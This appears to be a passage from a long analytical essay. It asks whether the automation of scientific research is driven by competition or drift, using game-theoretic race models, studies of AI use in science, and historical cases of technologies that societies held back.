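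Milner and Solstad use Sweden to show how the pressure works. When the Crimean War broke out in 1853, Sweden's parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that railways might spread cholera. The war made Europe look much less safe, and the state soon decided to pay for the main lines. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways. Swedes had known for years that trains could move troops, so a new military use doesn't explain the decision to fund them.

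This supports the competition premise, because a foreign threat led a government to override opposition at home. But countries also adopted these technologies when power was concentrated, only more slowly, so the results don't show that any country would have refused railways if it had faced less competition. The results also concern the spread of existing technologies, which most countries got from abroad. For these twenty technologies, Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention.

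They also say that their theory may apply less well to technology that is cutting-edge or closely tied to weapons, because a few powerful states can agree to keep it from everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear technology. A few companies in a few countries now control the most advanced automated research, so in this respect it resembles weapons technology more than widely used technology such as tractors.

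### When selection is weak

Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose an automated company and a rival that keeps its scientists start out the same size. If the automated company grows 10% a year relative to its rival, it will be twice as large in about seven years. If it gains only 1% a year, doubling will take about 70 years, which leaves a lot of time to change the rules. The gap could widen quickly in AI research, where a better system can help build the next one, but would probably widen slowly in field ecology.

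Selection also needs enough competitors for some to try something different. In a city with thousands of restaurants, bad ones close every week and somebody is always testing a new idea. There are only a few leading AI companies, and rich investors or a parent company can cover their losses for years. If all of them kept scientists in charge, no fully automated company would exist to take their customers.

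Some institutions are protected from competition. A publicly funded university that publishes less than an automated rival comes under pressure only if its funders start comparing the two, so the funders partly decide how much competitive pressure it faces.

Finally, selection favours whatever works best, so it leads to strong automation only if machines do at least as well alone.

### Two games with nearly the same payoffs

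Companies and governments can also look ahead. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to fully automate their research. Each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both automate. A company that holds back alone gets 0. The best choice for each company depends on how much it would get by automating alone.

| Your company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
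| Automate, if doing so alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Automate, if doing so alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |

If a company gets 5 by automating alone, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Automating gets a company 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival automates too. Each company therefore automates, regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. Talking to each other wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

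If automating alone yields 3, the companies are in an assurance game. Each does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by automating if its rival automates, so it has to estimate what the rival will do. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back yields 4*q* on average, while automating yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is better when 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, so *q* must be greater than two thirds.

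*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the same four numbers for the "stag hunt", the traditional name for this game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag has a better result if both do it, but hunting the hare is less risky. If a company has no idea what its rival will do and assumes a one-half chance that the rival will automate, it expects 2 points from holding back and 2.5 from automating. It will therefore automate, even though both companies would prefer that neither did.

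Rivals also usually face each other more than once, which can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the companies choose again every year, and each holds back until the other automates, then automates for good. The first to automate gains 1 point that year and loses 2 in every later year. If the rivalry has a probability *δ* of continuing for another year, the expected loss is 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is greater than the gain whenever *δ* is above one third, as it easily is in most business rivalries.

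But the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if other companies notice the cheating in time and can still respond. Both are doubtful in AI research. The work takes place inside private data centres, and a company that cheats gains a better AI researcher, which could put it too far ahead for retaliation to matter.

### How many rivals a company has to trust

Restraint is harder to justify when a company has more rivals. Suppose it has five, each is 90% likely to hold back, their decisions are independent, and holding back is worthwhile only if all of them do the same. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game above, so the company should automate. With only three equally reliable rivals, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%, and the company should hold back. With five rivals, restraint makes sense only if each is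 a little over 92% likely to hold back.

Real companies' decisions are not independent. If the same inspectors enforce the same law on all five rivals, and that law works 90% of the time, the chance that all of them comply may be close to 90%. But each rival is also estimating whether the others will hold back. If each puts that chance at only 59%, each will automate, and the original estimate of 90% was far too optimistic.

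### How a belief can make itself true

In an assurance game, people can bring about an outcome by predicting it. Suppose two companies are each 80% confident that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 3.2 and automating has one of 2.8, so both hold back. Then a respected economist persuades them that automated science is inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 50%. Both now automate, although their technology, costs and wishes have not changed. The economist's prediction caused this outcome, but its accuracy makes it look as if he understood the industry very well.

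In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would automate whether or not they believed automation was inevitable. That belief changes the result only when they could otherwise have avoided automating.

### What racers know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses once how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care. In the model, having more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, a disaster can also become more likely when the teams know more about each other's skill or their own.

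Suppose two teams care only about winning safely themselves, and both know that one is 0.2 ahead. If the leader takes more than 0.2 care, the other team can win by taking less. The leader therefore takes only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If neither team knew who was ahead, both might be more careful, because cutting care a little would make a disaster more likely while only slightly improving the chance of winning.

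However, these teams choose only once, so no team can see a rival cutting corners and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced AI is ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

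If the risk is low enough, both companies race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and companies that care only about profit can restrain themselves without government involvement, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the result depends on what the companies expect each other to do, as in an assurance game. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

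In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about rivals helps companies keep to a shared pace. If companies can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, one that departs from that pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much care to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to detect a rival's cheating. AI companies make these decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to whether they should know more about each other.

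Both models are about disasters that would also hurt the racers, which limits what we can learn from them about automated science. An AI company could still make profits after scientists lost their role in research. If that loss were the only harm, the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be zero and both companies would race. Companies might agree to slow down until AI was safe, and then remove scientists from research anyway.

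### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who were recruited online and paired, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

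The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Their main findings come from exploratory analyses done afterwards and still need to be confirmed in another experiment.

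The clearest finding is that players responded to their opponents' choices. For players who were level with their opponents and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The effect in the title is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

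Participants may also have played Unsafe simply because it scored well. If both played Unsafe in a round, each earned 2 points, compared with 1 each if both played Safe. A single round is therefore what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers not to cooperate, and both do better when neither cooperates than when both do.

The prize and the risk of a setback can make the whole race much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 27 each, if one player's setback doesn't affect the other's share of the prize. But a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, and can expect about 103. When the maximum risk is only 10%, two players who always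 choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each, slightly more than if they always chose Safe, so they have little reason to regret racing.

The experiment has other limits. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how they would have behaved without one. Players risked only their own earnings, while an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race. Internet users playing a short game for small stakes may not behave like a company's board. The results still suggest that people can become less careful because their rivals have, even when they don't especially enjoy taking risks.

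### Whether a state should race

Some people in government and the AI industry think it would be a terrible mistake for the United States to hold back, because China might not. They expect companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, and think the first country to control it could dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more cautious. In a January 2026 essay, Semafor reported, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

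Automated research is an important part of this fear. If AI systems can improve AI, a country with a lead of a few months might extend it until nobody could catch up.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no state's interest, even if the state cares only about itself. They first set out the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With these payoffs, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, so each should race.

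Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the numbers. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race leaves less time to test AI systems and to negotiate, which makes it more likely that people lose control of AI or misuse it. A race could also lead to war, since a state that thought its rival was about to win might attack first. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate. Its rivals might steal its AI, sabotage its data centres or be close enough behind to defend themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that, with these payoffs, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

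But racing is still the safer choice with these payoffs. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So a state with even slight doubts that its rival will hold back would do better to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make two further arguments that could change this. One is that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint research on safety. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the states would be in an assurance game, and each should hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do so. The other is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If the United States races to beat China, it gives China more reason to race, and could create a competitor it would not otherwise have had. China may also wrongly conclude that restraint was never possible.

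Supporters of racing can reply that if China is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever the United States does, so American racing would slightly increase the risk of catastrophe and greatly reduce the risk of Chinese domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this objection but don't say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. They think no state can be certain of that. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models.

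This part of their case has become less convincing. In November 2025, President Trump said in his order launching the Genesis Mission that America was in a race for technological dominance. Such language gives China a reason to race, though it doesn't prove that China is doing so.

The disagreement is largely about whether a race would be worse than letting a rival win. If a race carried a serious risk of human extinction, it might be worse than living under a rival's domination, and it would then be better to hold back even if the rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their calculations. Someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that domination is a real danger will conclude that it is better to race if the rival does.

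### Which game AI companies and states are in

According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state arms whatever its rivals do, and as a stag hunt, in which it would rather not arm if it expected them to hold back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which uses game theory to test the safety of AI systems, treats races to build more capable technology as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

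The heads of the leading AI companies say they would like everyone to slow down. Amodei and Hassabis said so at Davos in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

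If the executives are sincere, they would rather all hold back than all race. But that is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so we can't tell from their statements which one they are in. To find out, we would need to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

An AI company would have good reason to keep automating its research even if its rivals stopped. Better AI research benefits the company within months, and outsiders can't easily see what it is doing with its own models. The companies are therefore probably in something close to a prisoner's dilemma when they decide how fast to automate their research. If they could see each other's progress and respond quickly, or if they thought a disaster was likely, they would be closer to an assurance game.

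It is harder to say which game the United States and China are in. If each mainly fears the other's lead, each might hold back if it were confident that the other would too. But the American government has also said that it wants dominance, which mutual restraint wouldn't give it. If it values dominance more than safety from a Chinese lead, assurance that China will hold back won't be enough to make it do the same.

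The evidence so far concerns speed and safety. There is much less evidence that AI companies want scientists to keep their role in research. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher, and executives who worry about the pace of AI also look forward to the discoveries AI will make. The companies may be in Deadlock here, since they would want to automate research even without rivals. Competition may make them do it sooner, but it isn't making them do something they dislike.

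Scientists are more likely to be caught in a prisoner's dilemma over their own role. An example is the chemist who lets an agent choose her experiments so that she doesn't lose her grant. If every chemist does the same, they all publish more, but there are no more grants than before, so those who liked choosing their own experiments have given that up without improving their chances. Funders could change this by judging applicants on a few of their best papers instead of on how many they publish. A chemist who kept choosing her own experiments would then be at less of a disadvantage.

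## How research could be automated without anyone deciding it

A laboratory with no rivals could also stop needing scientists. For example, the staff of a national seed bank with secure funding might let an AI agent clean their data because the work is dull. Two years later, the agent also plans the germination tests because its plans are usually good. When a botanist retires, the director doesn't replace her because there is little left for a successor to do. Eventually he approves the agent's reports without reading them because he has never found a mistake that mattered. The seed bank ends up running without botanists, though each decision was sensible and nobody chose that outcome.

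This is drift, in which many small choices lead to an outcome that nobody chose or compared with the alternatives. In a race, actors choose to automate because of their rivals, and they may know exactly what they are giving up. Racing companies need some assurance about each other before they can stop, whereas the director could have stopped at any time if he had seen where he was heading. Real laboratories will often race and drift at once.

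Drift could lead to automated science even if the competition premise is false. But drift is a poor reason to call automated science inevitable, because an outcome nobody chose may still have been easy to prevent.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

Langdon Winner, the political theorist who wrote *Autonomous Technology*, later called this kind of inattention technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess, 2015) quotes his 1986 remark that we "so willingly sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of everyday life". People get so used to a technology that they think about it politically only when it has obviously done harm. Winner wanted them to see technology as a kind of legislation. If a funder's website accepts only research plans that an AI agent can carry out, that requirement acts as a rule about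 how to do science, even though no committee voted on it.

Hess warns against explaining all this by habits of mind. He points out that large corporations and wealthy donors have worked hard to spread the idea that technology companies should be free of regulation. His warning applies to AI too. Universities and scientists may be automating research without deciding to, but OpenAI is building an automated researcher on purpose.

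*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why drift might be hard to reverse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, so they have less reason to listen to them. The paper warns that AI could free many other institutions from their dependence on people, and that people would then lose much of their influence over those institutions.

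They don't discuss research in detail, but say one could make a similar argument about it. Today a government that wants discoveries has to train scientists and let them pursue their own questions and publish inconvenient results. If it could buy discoveries without scientists, it might continue to do both out of goodwill, but it would no longer have to.

Their account is partly about competition, but what they call "anticipatory disinvestment" is the part closest to drift. Firms and individuals stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over, which makes that outcome more likely.

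### From dull tasks to lost skills

Researchers start by delegating work that nobody minds giving up. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, Trotta (2026) recalls a colleague who could now do in a day what used to take three months, by telling a language model what code to write. Once this works, it is hard to say where to stop. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem.

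Many mathematicians seem to agree. Abrishami reports that the share of math preprints (papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new preprints in two branches of mathematics from one week in September. He found that 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 5% reported using it only for things such as language and figures, and 4% reported not using it. The other 56% had no statement about AI use.

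These counts miss authors who don't disclose that they used AI. Some of the increase since April may come from authors who were already using it and have only now started to say so. The statements also rarely show how much the author understood. Huiberts complains in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* that authors who write that a model proved three of their lemmas are dividing up credit, not describing their method.

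When work takes less time, people come to expect more of it. arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions took eight years to double and then two years to nearly double again, partly because AI tools make some of the work faster and easier. A hiring committee that gets used to longer publication lists will start to find a list of the old length thin, even though no member voted to raise the standard.

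A professor who has to publish more can take on students or run more agents. Trotta fears that universities will replace PhD fellowships with much cheaper credits for commercial AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had never led a project. That was 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other teams. Teams using AI had only 11% fewer established scientists. This doesn't show that fewer people are being trained overall, because scientists who use AI also publish more papers and might run more teams.

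The professor now has more results to check and perhaps fewer students to help. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors in it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. But reading takes time, and someone with ten arguments to check might leave it to the models. Journals and conferences are under similar pressure. Trotta reports that one large AI conference was testing AI-assisted peer review to cope with a record 31,000 submissions.

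People who stop checking a machine's work may lose the ability to do so. Shah, in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, writes, without giving figures, that pilots who rely too much on autopilot become worse at handling emergencies, and that medical students trained with unrestricted AI do worse than their peers once it is taken away. Trotta cites an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity and did worse than others, but says only that such effects plausibly carry over to science. Writing an essay for an experiment is very different from spending ten years learning chemistry, so the evidence that scientists will lose their skills is still thin.

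### What it would cost to go back

A laboratory can take back a routine task whenever it likes, but the work will take longer. Trotta's colleague would spend three months on what now takes a day. The laboratory can also go back to checking results by hand, as long as it still employs people who know how.

Expectations about output are harder to lower, because hiring committees and funders would have to change how they judge people.

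Lost training takes the longest to replace. Suppose a field has 900 scientists with careers of 30 years, so that 30 retire each year and 30 beginners replace them. If the field starts training 20 a year instead, it will still have 800 scientists after ten years, and few people will notice a problem. After 30 years it will have 600. If it then goes back to training 30 a year, it will need another 30 years to return to 900. It could recover faster by training more beginners, but it would have a third fewer scientists to teach them.

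If the field stops training new scientists altogether, after 30 years it will have nobody left to teach beginners or check the machines. Even with good teachers, training a new generation takes a long time. Among the scientists Hao and colleagues studied, those who didn't use AI took an average of 8.7 years to lead their first project.

So the cheapest time to stop drifting is before training has declined much, when there is least evidence that anything is wrong.

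### Good for scientists, narrower for science

Hao and colleagues also provide the best evidence that AI can help individual scientists while harming science as a whole. They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers that used AI. The model's labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect).

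Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner and were more likely to become leaders at all.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to map each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew many samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI, and it was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred smaller fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that their authors were working on similar things without engaging with each other's results.

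Scientists seem to have used AI most where there was plenty of data. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. A geologist who moves to a question with more data has good reasons for moving. Neither she nor anyone else has decided that fewer people should study questions with little data, such as how a natural phenomenon began.

Hao and colleagues admit that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who adopt AI may be more ambitious or better funded, though the advantages remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. The narrowing is also a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and those that used it made up only 0.75% of the total. They can't have narrowed science as a whole very much yet, but they could if most papers came to resemble them.

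Most of the AI in these papers was also much older than today's agents and helped scientists find patterns in data. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* suggests that language models could make the problem worse. When researchers find a type of paper that gets past reviewers, others copy it, and language models are extremely good at this kind of copying. The blog's example is the survey experiment in political science, which is easy to run and publish but often teaches us little. It also points out that none of this is inevitable. Autotune probably made pop music blander on average, but some musicians have used it to make strange new sounds.

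### Whether institutions notice in time

Stories about drift can make people seem passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for a scenario in which all feedback makes things worse. In real societies, people who dislike where a technology is taking them organise, protest and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice the drift and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

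arXiv shows an institution noticing. In 2025 it began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere before it would post them. The Decoder reported that it might extend this to other subjects. In May 2026 it announced penalties for authors who submit clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references, according to Economist Writing Every Day. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reported doubts that its staff could enforce this on so many papers. Then, on October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

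Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October. This is weak evidence that the limit failed, because October has one more day than September and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is also too short to tell whether the limit slowed the growth. But the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out an obvious gap in the limit. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

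Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. She is right, but someone has to look at the papers, and the alternative is to let machines do more of that work.

Mathematicians have responded too. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require a statement about AI use in all new submissions by the end of 2026. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a $15 million programme from the Simons Foundation to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for part of it, so companies that sell AI tools are helping to fund the discussion of how to judge those tools. This is a mild example of the influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

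Institutions respond fastest to problems that cause trouble immediately. arXiv introduced its limit after a month in which submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. A student who never learns to spot a bad result causes no trouble for years. Of the responses Torres lists, the most relevant to this danger comes from a group of geometers, who made recommendations for PhD students and supervisors. They advise researchers to keep authority over which questions matter and to personally verify everything an AI produces. This is only advice, and the students who most need it may have supervisors who are too busy to follow it.

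### Whether heavy use has to end in strong automation

People have long worried about losing skills to tools. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) recalls that King Thamus, in Plato, feared writing would ruin people's memories. People did lose something, but writing also let them argue across centuries. Bjerre thinks AI harms us only if we lose the ability to understand, judge and redirect the work. He cites a trial in which 70 clinicians raised their diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% by using AI as a second opinion, while remaining responsible for the diagnosis. The trial shows that people and machines can work well together, but it doesn't show whether those clinicians would be better or worse on their own five years later.

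Avasthi likewise thinks that research with AI agents is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. The mathematician András Juhász takes a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

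Heavy use of AI needn't lead to strong automation. When calculators took over arithmetic, people still had to know which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it can increasingly make that judgment too. Even if AI never becomes good enough to replace a competent scientist, gradually relying on it more could lead to strong automation by making scientists less competent.

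Suppose an agent gets 10% of its results wrong, and the scientist who checks them catches half the errors, leaving 5% wrong. The automation is weak, because the work would suffer if she left. Her successor learned the subject mostly from the agent and catches none of its errors. The work would be no worse without him, so the automation is now strong, even though the agent hasn't improved and twice as many results are wrong.

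Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists must oversee their agents and answer for what the agents produce, because a machine can't be held morally responsible. But giving the successor a duty to find the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the successor still lacks the ability to find them.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A university department could run a simpler check by giving its students a set of results with known errors each year and counting how many errors they find without AI. If the number kept falling, the department would notice while it still had people who could teach students to find them.

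## Technologies that were held back despite strong incentives

A department that finds its students losing their skills can change its own teaching, but it can't stop other universities from automating. If the coordination premise is true, no rule or agreement can stop them either. We can test that premise against history, since people have sometimes gone without technologies they had strong reasons to pursue.

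The most detailed cases come from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), three studies by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts. He looked for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but went without it because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the planet's environment to counteract climate change. The most discussed method is to release tiny particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* cites a higher cost, $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided, but this is still a small fraction of the estimated benefit.

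Any single actor would get only a small part of those trillions. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might be able to afford geoengineering, but it would risk a backlash in its main markets. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would see a net gain of roughly $10 billion a year, which makes governments the most likely to try.

Climate scientists were the first to hold back geoengineering. Until 2006 publishing on it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, and government agencies that relied on their advice rarely funded it. Environmental groups, often together with indigenous groups, campaigned against proposed outdoor experiments.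 Scientists tried to run two such experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead.

Large countries seem unwilling to use the technology until outdoor experiments have measured its risks, but opponents of those experiments argue that nobody has shown it to be safe. A fairly small number of people therefore held back, without a treaty, something potentially worth trillions by stopping it at an early stage.

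### Nuclear power

Countries with similar technology have made very different choices about nuclear power. France turned to it after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions. By 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. In 2008 a new government called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In a second referendum in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

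The United States never decided to give up nuclear power. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and such protests grew into national organisations. The organisations never won a national vote against nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts couldn't tell whether activists had intended this or whether the commission had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

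To estimate what Americans gave up, AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of their electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. With cheaper construction, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. The estimated loss is much smaller if the nuclear plants replace natural gas, which would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

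Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power in Germany after mass protests over Fukushima. Closing half the plants cost about $1.6 billion a year in higher operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

Holding back a technology can also keep it expensive. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost to 51% of its original level, and ten would cut it to 11%. A country that stops building early never gets the cheap reactors, and opponents can then say that reactors are too expensive.

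### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting to see who catches the disease. The trial can take two months, whereas the last stage of ordinary testing usually takes many months or years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part in one. Only one such trial went ahead, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

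AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over about 25 months, so having vaccines two months sooner would be worth $0.8–1.8 trillion. The same method gives about 100,000 fewer American deaths, though comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives about 20,000.

These figures assume that everything could have been ready by July 2020. But AI Impacts also reports that preparing a challenge trial, which includes growing the virus and finding a safe dose, takes at least eight months and usually more than a year. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. A challenge trial could therefore have saved the two months only if somebody had started preparing before the pandemic or had skipped steps. The Prindle Institute's *Medical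 Challenge Trials* describes another study, which puts the possible saving at one to eight months.

The main obstacle was the review boards that decide whether medical research is ethical. Congress created them in 1974 after several scandals, including one at the Willowbrook School, where researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. If a trial succeeds, the scientists get the credit, but if it goes badly, people blame the board that approved it. Researchers can't appeal a board's decision. A drug company might have earned billions by finishing sooner, but the board members who could refuse approval would have received none of that money.

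Challenge trials are not an example of a technology that was refused. According to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*, they are now standard in testing vaccines for malaria, dengue and yellow fever, and were indispensable in developing the R21 malaria vaccine.

### Who could have kept the gains

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the group's three case studies, doubts that they show people resisting a strong temptation. It says the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Society would have gained enormously, but most of the gain would have gone to people who had no say in the decision. The paper also questions whether Pfizer or Moderna would have profited from an earlier vaccine, since demand wasn't changing very quickly. The study of challenge trials, however, says they probably would have made billions.

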